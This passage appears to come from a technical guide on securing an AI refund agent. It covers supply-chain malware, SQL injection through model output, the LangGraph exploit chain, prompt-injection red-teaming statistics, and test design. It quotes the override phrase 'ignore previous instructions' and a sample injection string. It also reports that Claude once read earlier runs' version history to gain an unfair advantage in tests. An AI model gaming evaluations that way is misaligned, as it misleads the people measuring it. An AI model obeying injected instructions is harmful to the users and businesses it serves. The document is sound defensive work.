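The malware also used the configuration files of coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. Some of these files can make an assistant run a command whenever a developer opens the project. Deleting the infected package may not stop the malware, because the assistant can start it again. The shop should review changes to these files the same way it reviews changes to code.

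A lock file would protect the shop as long as nobody added or updated a package while the infected versions were available. Signatures would help less, since a worm with a publisher's real credentials may be able to produce valid ones. If the malware did get in, a network allowlist would make it harder to send stolen data out. Of these measures, removing long-lived publishing keys from build machines and other ordinary machines would probably have limited the worms most, because a worm that finds no keys can't spread.

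In 2026, attackers also compromised LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. Such a library often handles the API keys for all of those providers. If the shop used LiteLLM, an infected version could steal the shop's keys for several providers at once, so each key should have its own spending limit and the shop should be able to replace all of them quickly.

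### How long to wait before updating

Many malicious versions last only a short time before someone reports them. The package that Anthropic's model published was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. A rule that blocked versions less than a day old would have kept it off those systems. GitHub now offers companies a firewall that checks npm packages before they reach a laptop, a build or a coding agent. It can block new versions for a period the company chooses, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026).

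Waiting to install new versions also delays security fixes. Suppose the refund agent uses 61 packages, each with one new version a month, or 732 versions a year. If one version in 10,000 were malicious and the shop installed every version on its first day, it would have about a 7 per cent chance of installing at least one malicious version that year. If other people found nine in ten malicious versions within a week, waiting seven days would reduce the chance to about 0.7 per cent. But if six of the 732 versions fixed flaws that an attacker could exploit in the shop's system, waiting would add seven days of exposure for each flaw, or 42 days in total.

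Both rates are invented, and the best waiting period depends on them. Attackers can quickly exploit a known flaw. Pluto Security reports that a working exploit for MCPfluence, an MCP vulnerability, appeared on a cybercrime forum 20 days after the vulnerability's disclosure. A seven-day wait would have left time to update, but a 30-day wait would not.

The shop can avoid most of the conflict by treating security fixes separately. It waits seven days before installing ordinary updates, but installs a security fix immediately if the flaw affects code the agent uses and a developer has read the changes. GitHub's reachability analysis helps with the first condition by checking whether a program calls the vulnerable function. The developer should also confirm the flaw in an independent advisory, because an attacker could otherwise skip the wait by labelling a malicious version an urgent fix. The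 seven-day wait does not protect against malware that stays inactive for a month.

### Tools on someone else's server

A package on the shop's machine stays the same until someone replaces it, but the refund tool runs on the payment company's server, where the shop has no file to hash. The company can change the code without changing the tool's address, its description or the format of its answers. It could also run different code for different customers, so a test from one account might not show how the tool behaves for another. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 67 per cent of the MCP servers in OX's study ran on infrastructure the publisher controlled.

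The server's web certificate proves only that the shop has reached a machine controlled by whoever holds the domain name, and that holder can change. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that an earlier OX study of 15,465 MCP servers found expired domains in the index, as well as servers reached through consumer tunnels, which connect a public address to a private computer. Anyone who registers an expired domain can get a valid certificate for it and receive calls from every agent that still uses the address.

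Some cloud hardware can produce a signed hash of the program it has loaded, a technique called remote attestation. This comes closer to pinning, but it works only if the server's operator offers it and lets customers inspect the matching code. If the source code is available, the shop's simplest option is to run its own pinned copy.

If the courier offers only a remote server, the developer can write a small local tool that calls it and describe the tool to the model herself. The tool sends the courier a parcel number without the customer's name, and accepts only a date and one of five status codes. It discards all other text, so the courier's server can't plant instructions in the model's input. The server can still return a wrong date and cause refunds for parcels that arrived on time. To catch this, the tool can look up a few old parcels each day whose delivery dates the shop already knows,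 and alert staff if a result changes.

The shop has to trust the payment company more, because the company's server has to move money. The shop can compare the company's daily statement with the refund service's log. The comparison would reveal the next morning if a £40 refund appeared in the statement as £400 or went to a different card.

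## Checking the code before it runs

The payment company's statement shows a wrong refund only after the money has gone. Static analysis, which means examining code or configuration without running it, lets developers find some of the mistakes behind wrong refunds much earlier. It works well on the scaffold and the tools because they are ordinary programs. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) covers 529 reported vulnerabilities in 77 projects, and 50.3 per cent of them were in the application layer, which gives an idea of how many are in such programs.

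### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is a pattern rule, which flags code with a certain structure. One rule might flag every place where a program joins pieces of text and passes the result to the database. A developer can write such a rule in minutes, but it also flags harmless code, such as a query made by joining two fixed strings.

A type checker confirms that each function receives the kind of value it expects. If the refund service stores amounts as whole pence, the checker reports any code that passes it the text "£40". Using whole pence also excludes NaN, the value that got past the first version of Mellafe Zuvic's payment limit. However, Python does not enforce type declarations when the program runs. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point, describes an example from LangGraph, a framework for building agents. LangGraph's code inserted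 values such as row limits directly into database queries. The code declared these values as integers, but a caller could supply text instead.

Secret scanning searches files for passwords and API keys. Scanners look for the fixed prefixes that many providers use for their keys, and for long strings that look random. For an agent, the scan should include prompts, tool configuration and saved test conversations, since developers paste working examples into all of them. It should also include old commits, because a key deleted from the current file remains in the history.

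Taint analysis follows data through a program. Developers name the sources, where untrusted data enters, and the sinks, which are operations that can do damage if an outsider controls their input. A web form is a typical source, and a database query or a shell command is a typical sink. The analyser reports every route from a source to a sink unless the data passes through a step the developers have listed as safe, such as conversion to a whole number.

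### Model output as an untrusted source

A first draft of the refund agent's lookup tool might look like this:

```
call  = model(prompt + customer_email)
order = call.arguments["order_number"]
rows  = db.run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = "
               + login.customer + " AND number = " + order)
```

The customer number comes from the login, as it should. The order number comes from the model, and a developer could easily mistake it for the program's own data, because the email appears nowhere in the query. But a customer can write that her order number is `4821 OR 1=1`. If the model copies this into its tool call, the condition in the query becomes "this customer and order 4821, or 1 equals 1". Databases evaluate AND before OR, so the condition is true for every row, and the tool returns every customer's orders. This can happen even when the model follows its instructions.

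The corrected version sends the values separately:

```
order = to_whole_number(call.arguments["order_number"])
rows  = db.run("SELECT price, delivered FROM orders
                WHERE customer = ? AND number = ?",
               [login.customer, order])
```

The question marks are placeholders in a parameterised query. The conversion rejects anything except a whole number before the query runs. A tool that searches by product name couldn't use the conversion, but the parameters would still protect it from SQL injection. The model can still pick the wrong order, but only from this customer's orders.

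Popular analysers would miss the flaw in the first version, even if the developers had named the email as a source. According to Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, CodeQL and Semgrep treat a model's reply as opaque and never mark it as a source. An analyser follows data through a function by reading the function's code, and no code describes what a model does with an email. The trail ends at the call to the model. The shop can start a new one with its own rule:

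```
source: the result of model(...)
sink:   the first argument of db.run(...)
safe:   to_whole_number(...)
```

With this rule, the analyser flags the first version and accepts the second, because only the first puts model output in the query's text. The rule also needs to cover tool results and notes from memory.

The same route can end in a command instead of a query. Xu and colleagues describe such a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant (CVE-2026-22175). An attacker's message went into the prompt, and if the model turned it into a call to the command tool, OpenClaw ran the command. The attacker could then obtain the machine's password file.

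### The LangGraph vulnerability chain

In June 2026, Check Point described how two ordinary flaws in LangGraph combined to give an attacker control of a server. LangGraph, made by the company LangChain, has over 50 million downloads a month, according to Porat. Its checkpointer saves an agent's state at each step. An application can search these saved states with `get_state_history()`, using a filter of field names and values, such as `user_id` and `alice`.

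The SQLite checkpointer sent values separately from the query text but pasted field names directly into it. OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), which reproduces LangChain's advisory, shows that a crafted field name could make the query return every saved state, which alone would expose other customers' conversations.

Porat found that an attacker could also use the field name to add a fake row to the query's results. LangGraph treated the row as a saved state and loaded it. It stored states in MessagePack, a compact binary format, which its developers had extended to rebuild Python objects. To rebuild an object, the loader imported whatever module and called whatever function the data specified, so an attacker who supplied the row could run commands on the server. According to Check Point, the attacker would gain the agent's API keys, its past conversations, the customer records it had handled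 and a foothold in the internal network.

The attack worked only on self-hosted systems that let users control the filter's field names. The checkpointer for Redis, another database, had the same query flaw. The attack did not affect LangChain's managed service, which uses PostgreSQL.

Ordinary rules could have caught both flaws in LangGraph's source code:

| Flaw | Rule that flags it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
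| Field names pasted into a query | No database query may contain text from a variable | Accept only field names from a fixed list |
| Stored data that decides which function runs | No program may import a module or call a function whose name comes from data | Rebuild only types on an approved list |

Reviewers probably missed the first flaw because the neighbouring code was correct. A reviewer who saw that the values went in as parameters could assume the whole query was safe. CIRCL's *GHSA-7p73-8jqx-23r8* (2025) dates an advisory about filter names in LangGraph's SQLite store, a neighbouring component, to 29 October 2025, three weeks before Check Point reported the checkpointer flaw. A search of the whole repository for the same pattern in October would probably have found the checkpointer flaw. Turning each confirmed flaw into a rule and running it over all the code is one of the easiest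 uses of static analysis.

OSV's *CVE-2025-64439* describes an earlier flaw in the same loader that could let an attacker's code run when the loader read states saved as JSON.

LangChain and Check Point disagree about how serious the MessagePack flaw was. LangChain's March 2026 advisory, in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), says that an attacker would first need to change the stored data, and that LangChain knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. The advisory's condition is too narrow, because Porat's attack worked without changing any stored data. The invented row existed only in the query's results. But LangChain had fixed the SQLite query in December, which broke Porat's attack chain, so its statement was reasonable for customers who had installed that update but wrong for those who had not.

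The severity scores barely reflect the combined danger. On a scale of 0 to 10, the query flaw scored 7.3, and The Hacker News reports 6.8 for the loader. A team that treated only scores of 9 and above as urgent would have put off fixing both.

Installing the updates doesn't fully restrict the loader. LangChain's *langgraph.checkpoint* states that the loader allows any Python type by default, and advises new applications to set `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK=true`. Without that setting, LangGraph logs a warning about an unregistered type but still loads it, according to LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules*. The setting is also easy to get wrong. In *How to register type in langgraph*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer named sog had tried to list approved types in a different environment variable. A reply explained that this variable didn't exist, and that LangGraph reads the real one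 only once, when a program imports LangGraph.

If the shop built its scaffold on LangGraph, it could add two rules to its pipeline. One would flag any call to `get_state_history()` that takes field names from a web request. The other would block a release unless the server's configuration, which takes effect before the program starts, turns on strict loading.

### Research on analysers for agents

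Tong Liu and colleagues had already built LLMSmith, which *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes as a static analysis tool that scans LLM systems for flaws that let an attacker run code. Their paper appeared in 2024, and *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives results from an earlier version. They found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, including 12 that let an attacker run code. Of the 51 applications they tested, 17 were vulnerable, 16 to code execution and one to SQL injection. In each case, the attacker could start from a prompt. The software dates from 2023, so the share of vulnerable applications may be quite different today. The tool's detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws the code contained in total.

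Static analysis can show that a route exists in the code, but not whether an email can get a model to take it. AgentFuzz, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, addresses this for taint-style flaws, in which untrusted data reaches a sink. It combines code analysis with fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs and watching what happens. The analysis locates the sinks and the tools that lead to them. The fuzzer then generates messages in everyday language, runs the agent on them, and keeps altering those that come closest to a sink. Chitraju and Pritom (2026), in *LLMs in DevSecOps*, include AgentFuzz among recent tools that test agents themselves.

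For the refund agent, "Where is order 4821?" would reach the lookup tool, so a fuzzer of this kind would vary the order number in that message until the database received altered SQL. Each alert includes a message that reproduces the problem, so false alarms are rare. But the fuzzer can't report a sink that none of its messages reach. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) extends fuzzing to flaws that involve several tools, for example when one tool saves text that another later runs as a command.

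Xu and colleagues' PRISM instead estimates how much of an input remains in the model's output. A model may copy a value, paraphrase it, summarise it, reduce it to a yes or no, or ignore it. PRISM uses 25 labels for such outcomes and stops following a value if all its labels mean that the value left no trace in the output. Three language models assign the labels by comparing the inputs and outputs of sample runs, and PRISM keeps the labels that at least two of them choose. Another model then checks whether the output reaches a sink.

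To test this, the researchers took 353 pairs, each consisting of one value in a prompt and one sink, from 62 Python files. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the value could influence the sink, and the majority said yes for 110 pairs. The counts below follow from the percentages that Xu and colleagues report:

| Method | Dangerous pairs found, out of 110 | False alarms, out of 243 |
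|---|---|---|
| Flag every pair | 110 | 243 |
| Ask GPT-5.5 directly | 43 | 19 |
| Ask DeepSeek-v4 directly | 75 | 54 |
| PRISM with GPT-5.5 | 103 | 39 |

PRISM removed most of the false alarms but missed seven dangerous pairs. It also classified six OpenClaw vulnerabilities correctly before and after they were fixed, although six cases are too few for a reliable rate. The larger worry is that the sample runs used plausible everyday values rather than attacks. A model that normally reduces an email to a category might copy part of it if the email contains an instruction to do so. Reviewers judged four of the 30 pairs labeled "Ignored" to be dangerous. For a sink that moves money, the shop should treat all model output as tainted and accept the extra alerts.

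The type of output can help in deciding which alerts to read first. Reviewers judged 52 of the 61 pairs in which the model produced code to be dangerous, and none of the 11 in which it produced a general summary.

### Sorting real alerts from false ones

An analyser with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an analyser detects 90 per cent of vulnerable code paths and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe ones. In a program with 10,000 paths, 20 of them vulnerable, it would find 18 real flaws, miss two, and flag about 200 of the 9,980 safe paths. Developers would receive about 218 alerts, of which only one in twelve would be real. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take more than 54 hours.

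A developer can save much of that time by first grouping alerts with a common cause. Perhaps 120 of the false alerts involve a single helper function that already sends values as parameters. Once she has read the function and listed it as safe, 98 alerts remain, including all 18 real ones, and the reading time falls to about 25 hours. She should record her reason beside the exception and set the pipeline to cancel the exception if anyone edits the function.

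Next she sorts the remaining alerts by what an attacker could do. She puts routes from an email to the refund service or the order database first and leaves those that only put odd text on an internal page for last. For each alert, she traces the data back from the sink and checks who can write the value, whether anything validates it on the way, and whether the code ever runs. If the flaw is real, she fixes it and adds a test with the input that would have triggered it.

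Alerts in new code are easier to handle. A change that adds 50 paths produces about one false alarm, which its author can resolve while she still remembers the code. The team can therefore put the old alerts in a backlog and block only changes that introduce new ones.

The share of alerts that are real depends on how common flaws are, so a result from a research sample may not apply to a whole program. Nearly a third of Xu and colleagues' pairs were dangerous, and PRISM wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the safe ones. At PRISM's error rates, a program with 10,000 paths and 20 flaws would produce about 1,600 false alarms and 19 real alerts. A team comparing analysers should run them on its own code.

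### Scanning prompts, tool descriptions and instruction files

Some scanners apply the same idea to text that a model reads. Rule-based scanners look for invisible characters, encoded passages, web addresses, keys and phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They're fast and produce the same result for the same text. They find forgotten keys and careless attacks, but miss reworded attacks. Other scanners use a language model to judge the text. They catch more reworded attacks, though the text can mislead the model.

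There is little evidence on how well these scanners work. Pluto Security tested five public scanners on malicious MCP servers and measured missed attacks. A full test would also need harmless files, because a scanner that flagged everything would catch every malicious server.

SQL has a complete grammar, so a program can determine exactly which characters in a query are commands and which are values. English has no such rule for separating dangerous instructions from safe ones. "Send a copy of every refund confirmation to this address" is an ordinary instruction if the address belongs to the shop's accountant, but theft if it belongs to a stranger. The wording is identical, so the scanner would need information about who owns the address.

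An instruction's effect also depends on the model and on the rest of its input. An attacker can put half of an instruction in a tool description and the other half in an order record, so that neither half looks suspicious. Xu and colleagues had a related problem when describing what models do with their inputs. They had to settle for a limited set of labels because the possible relationships between input and output form a continuous range, and the same value can behave differently in two prompts. A list of dangerous instructions would be incomplete for the same reasons.

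A scanner can still answer narrower questions reliably by comparing the text with other files. For the refund agent, the pipeline could check that:

- every tool named in the prompt exists in the release manifest
- every web or email address appears on the shop's own list
- the approval limit in the prompt matches the £100 in the permission policy
- the text contains no invisible characters.

These checks would also catch some honest mistakes, such as an instruction to call a tool that a developer has removed. They can't show whether the refund policy is sensible, so a named person still has to read each edit.

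### Language models as code reviewers

A language model can find flaws that fixed rules miss, because it can compare code with its apparent purpose. Suppose a function called `refund_own_order` never checks who owns the order. The function contains no forbidden pattern and passes no tainted text to the database as SQL. A model may still detect the missing check, because the function's name implies that users can refund only their own orders.

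The reliability of models at this task is harder to establish. *VULSOLVER* (2025) describes an older benchmark on which models classified code with over 80 per cent accuracy on simple tasks, but scored below 30 per cent when they had to locate the flaw precisely. In Xu and colleagues' newer test, four models that received the code, the prompt and a sample output found between 39 and 68 per cent of the dangerous pairs. GPT-5.5 found 43 pairs alone and 103 as part of PRISM, where it only had to trace the output through the program. A team will probably get more from a reviewing model by asking it to examine one alert and one route than by asking whether a whole repository is secure.

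Chitraju and Pritom found only three studies of LLM-based security review that met their criteria, and these mostly used open-source code or other non-production settings. Models designed for longer reasoning did better in one study, and a model fine-tuned for security review outperformed untuned models in another. Scores may also be too high. PrimeVul, a study Chitraju and Pritom cite, found duplicates, wrong labels and leaked data in the datasets researchers use for such tests. If a flaw was in a model's training data, the model may recognise it without analysing the code. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on agents that do security work and notes that a correct final result doesn't show whether the agent used its evidence faithfully.

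The shop can run its own small test. A developer takes 20 old changes, puts a known flaw back into ten of them, and has the model review each change five times. If the model finds a missing ownership check in only three of five runs, a review that reports no problems in the next change is weak evidence that the change is safe.

A reviewing model can also be vulnerable to prompt injection, since it reads comments as well as code. An attacker might add a comment claiming that the security team has already approved the next line. Removing comments before the review blocks this attack, but it also removes explanations that help the model detect when code doesn't match its stated purpose. The shop could run the review with and without comments and have a developer check any differences in the results. The reviewing model should be able to add warnings, but not to dismiss alerts from the fixed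 rules or approve a change.

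## Testing the running agent

Dynamic testing means running the system on chosen or generated inputs and observing what it does. The shop needs it because neither a developer nor a reviewing model can predict from the code alone how the refund agent will handle a particular email. The shop starts with tests that take milliseconds and need no model, then adds slower tests that involve more of the real system, so it finds simple coding mistakes before paying for thousands of model calls.

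### What counts as a failure

An agent's reply is poor evidence of what it did. It might say it can't refund an order after paying £40 to the wrong person, or promise a refund that it never issued. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the outside systems when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

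At the end of each run, the shop's test program reads the payment ledger, the order database, the outgoing mail and the agent's memory. The run fails if:

- money went to a card other than the one that paid for the order
- the refunds on an order add up to more than its price
- the agent paid a claim that the policy excludes
- a reply or a memory note contains another customer's data
- a customer with a fair claim got neither a refund nor a referral to staff.

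The test program should check whether a refund was permissible without relying on the refund service's own decision. Otherwise, a wrong rule in the service could both cause a bad refund and make the test pass. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) likewise used a check that did not rely on any of the defences being compared.

Anthropic also advises grading the result instead of requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. For example, an agent shouldn't fail a test for looking up an order twice, since this does no harm. A second model can score the tone of the replies once staff have compared a sample of its scores with their own, but an agent that makes a wrong payment should fail however polite its reply is.

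### Unit tests with a simulated model

Unit tests each check one small part of a program. To write them for the scaffold and the refund service, a developer replaces the model with a few lines of code that return a prepared tool call. In one test, this code requests a £400 refund for the £40 kettle, and the test passes only if the request is refused and the ledger stays the same. In other tests, the code calls a tool that doesn't exist, leaves out the amount, or keeps requesting order lookups forever. The scaffold should stop the endless lookups after the twelfth model call.

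These tests give the same result every time, so a single failure means there is a bug. They can also simulate a model that an attacker controls completely, a worst case that might not occur in thousands of runs with a real model.

Past incidents are a good source of tests, but running the agent again rarely reproduces a failure. *Chronicle* (2026) solves this by recording every model call and tool call. A developer can then run new code at chosen points and use the recorded answers everywhere else. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, full replay reproduced each run identically 20 times without calling a model. For every incident, the resulting test failed without the fix and passed with it. Six cases is a small sample, and the method can't test a new prompt using the model's recorded answers to the old one.

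### Fuzzing the refund service

A fuzzer generates inputs that developers didn't think of when they wrote their unit tests. It starts with a valid refund request and changes it, for instance by making the amount negative or a fraction of a penny, replacing a number with text, or leaving out or repeating a field. It can also send two identical requests at the same moment. If both pass the check before the service records either one, the customer receives £80 for a £40 kettle.

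Developers give the fuzzer rules that must hold after every request, because nobody can write down the correct answer to 100,000 generated requests. For example, refunds on an order must never exceed its price, every payment must match a valid token, and a refused request must leave the ledger unchanged. The fuzzer saves any request that breaks a rule, and the developers turn it into a unit test. AgentFuzz applies the same method to messages that the agent reads.

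Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much such variations matter. They prepared 33 variants of harmful tool calls and ran them against four kinds of check:

| Check | Harmful variants it let through, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the user's task | 1 |

In their simulations, the simple and hardened checks performed equally well against attackers who didn't vary the arguments. When an attacker varied them and had 25 attempts, the simple checks failed in 85 per cent of campaigns and the hardened ones in 31 per cent. The researchers assumed how often the simulated model would obey, so these percentages are less reliable than the counts in the table, which come from code they ran. Still, a team that tested only with ordinary attack emails could have concluded that the two were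 equally good.

### Whole tasks in a sandbox

The next tests use the real model and prompt, with invented customers and a simulated payment company. The test machine holds no live keys. Each case consists of an email, an order and the state that should result.

Every run should start from a fresh copy of the test environment. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Shared faults can also make the agent look worse than it is. If the test machine runs out of memory, 40 runs may fail for one reason unrelated to the agent.

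Test cases can be wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a set of research tasks. Its score rose to 95 per cent after Anthropic fixed faults in the test and used a less restrictive scaffold. One fault was a grader that rejected 96.12 because the correct answer was listed as 96.124991. Developers should therefore read the transcripts of failed runs before editing the prompt.

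Each test email also needs several runs, because passing once is weak evidence when the agent's actions vary between runs. Princeton researchers who tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs told NIST that accuracy alone is not enough to judge an agent's reliability.

### Attack tests

An attack test plants an instruction in something the agent reads and checks whether the agent carries it out. The result depends heavily on who wrote the attacks, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, demonstrated in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent that used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests ran in AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a messaging system and a bank. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task and came across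 data containing instructions for a malicious one.

The strongest of the existing attacks succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. CAISI and red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model using a random sample of the workspace tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the team had not designed them for those environments. The model is long out of date, but the gap still matters because a team that ran only the existing attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about seven.

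CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25. With an independent 57 per cent chance on each attempt, practically every attack would have worked within 25 attempts, so the model probably resisted some of the tasks nearly every time. CAISI recommends reporting results for each task separately, because running a malicious program does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

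Gray Swan later ran a much larger public competition, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers, and CAISI contributed to the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a model scored the reply.

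Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2 per cent of attempts, and beat every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants eventually beat even Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, so its low rate per attempt offers limited reassurance.

These rates don't predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked providers to switch off their filters. Real attackers usually have a harder time, but participants couldn't continue an attack over several turns. Participants also put more effort into some models and scenarios than others, and the organisers ran each attack only once per model. When they later repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed.

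The shop will learn more from testing with attacks that have beaten a robust model, whichever model it rents. In the competition, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models in 44 to 81 per cent of cases, but none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that robustness did not consistently follow capability, so the shop can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

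*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then had 16 cooperating AI agents search for new attacks in 100 new scenarios, with up to 320 attempts in each. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66.

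The attacker's strength made a large difference. Weaker attacking models almost never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, so a good score against a weak attacker is poor evidence that a model is secure. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and Google had turned off the defences outside its models. The study therefore measures how often a model follows a planted instruction, not how often a protected system does damage.

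### Why a fixed test set loses value

A test email helps predict how the agent will treat new emails only until someone adjusts the agent to pass that test. If a developer stops a successful attack by adding a sentence to the prompt, the test will pass, but the same attack in different words may still work. After 50 such repairs, the agent may pass every test and be only slightly safer. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, suggest automating part of this work by letting a model revise the prompt until a failing test passes. This saves time, but it can also fit the prompt to the tests much faster.

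NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting results confuse different kinds of performance. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. The shop needs to estimate the second, because its customers' emails will differ from the test emails.

It helps to hide some tests from the developers. NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The shop can do the same on a small scale by giving 300 attack emails to an employee who doesn't work on the prompt. She reports only how many runs failed and what kind of harm they did. If a developer has to see an email to repair a fault, the employee moves it to the visible set and writes a new one.

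Hidden tests still go out of date as attackers change their methods, so the shop also needs fresh attacks. Its staff can write some, an automated attacker can generate others, and public competitions can provide more ideas. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the Gray Swan competition up to August 2026 and a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents in production.

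### Regression tests

A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. To find regressions, a team reruns the same tests before and after each change, so these tests should stay fixed, while the hidden attacks should change. For an agent, changing any entry in the release manifest can cause a regression. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends an automatic rerun whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or the underlying documents change significantly. The rerun checks whether the new output breaks a constraint, not whether the wording is the same.

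With a real model, the same test email can fail one day and pass the next even if nothing has changed. Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a change because of one noisy run, and instead track pass rates over batches. However, an overall pass rate can hide a serious fault. If 30 of 600 test emails concern late parcels, and the pass rate for those 30 falls from 98 to 80 per cent, the overall rate falls by less than one percentage point. *CASPER* (2026) therefore looks for regressions in groups of related cases.

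The fast tests use a simulated model and can run on every code change. Changes to the prompt, model or tools also need tests that run whole tasks and attacks with the real model, because the fast tests can't measure their effect.

### A release gate for the refund agent

A release gate is a set of conditions, fixed in advance, that a version must meet before customers use it. For release 42, the shop might set these:

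| Test | Runs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests with a simulated model | Each test once | All pass |
| Fuzzing of the refund service | 100,000 requests | No request breaks a rule |
| Ordinary emails | 600 for each release | Release 42 doesn't make significantly more errors than release 41 |
| Fair claims among the ordinary emails | 300 | At least 285 customers get the right refund |
| Hidden attack emails | 300 | No unauthorised payment or disclosure |

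An agent that meets the last condition may still have a small failure rate. If it failed in 1 per cent of runs, the chance of 300 runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Such a result is therefore unlikely at a failure rate of 1 per cent or more, and statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. The common textbook formula would wrongly give a margin of error of zero here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

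Even a failure rate of 1 per cent gives an attacker about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. At the shop's limit of ten emails a day, one customer account could make those attempts in ten days.

Comparing two releases takes more runs than most people expect. Suppose release 41 mishandles 2 per cent of ordinary emails, and the shop wants to notice if release 42 mishandles 5 per cent. The usual formula gives the number of runs for each release:

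```
runs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 - 0.02)²
     = about 585
```

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the releases are equally good, counting differences in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which means it detects a real difference of this size four times in five. The shop rounds 585 up to 600. If release 41 makes 12 errors, the gate stops release 42 if it makes 24 or more. A smaller difference doesn't prove that the releases are equally good, since the test would miss a deterioration of the size it was designed to detect one time in five.

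All three calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the test emails resemble the ones the agent will receive. The runs are not independent if the shop reaches 300 by sending 30 attack emails ten times each. If the agent always treats the same email the same way, the shop has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. Emails by the same author cause a milder version of this problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) recommends planning the number of separate sources as well as the number of test items.

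Attackers undermine the second assumption because they choose their emails. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than 63 per cent, while one who keeps resending an email that the agent always resists will never succeed. No general rule reliably predicts how repeated attempts affect an attacker's chances. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed in their simulations that defences in the prompt weaken with every attempt, but their results with the larger of two real models contradicted this.

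Repeated attempts also make a pass less reliable. A version with a 1 per cent failure rate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 attack runs. If the team submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The shop should log every attempt at the gate and use new hidden emails after a failure.

### Measuring usefulness beside security

An agent that refuses every refund passes all the attack tests. The shop therefore has to judge attacks and fair claims together. Here are invented results for three versions:

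| Version | Unauthorised effects in 300 attacks | Fair claims paid correctly, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every refund | 0 | 0 |
| Release 42 | 0 | 291 |
| Release 42 with a strict filter | 0 | 264 |

The filter rejects emails that contain typical attack phrases, so it also rejects a genuine customer's email that says "please ignore my earlier message, the kettle is broken after all". It prevents 27 customers from getting their refunds, with no measured gain in security. It might still reduce the failure rate, which is already below 1 per cent, but 300 runs are too few to tell.

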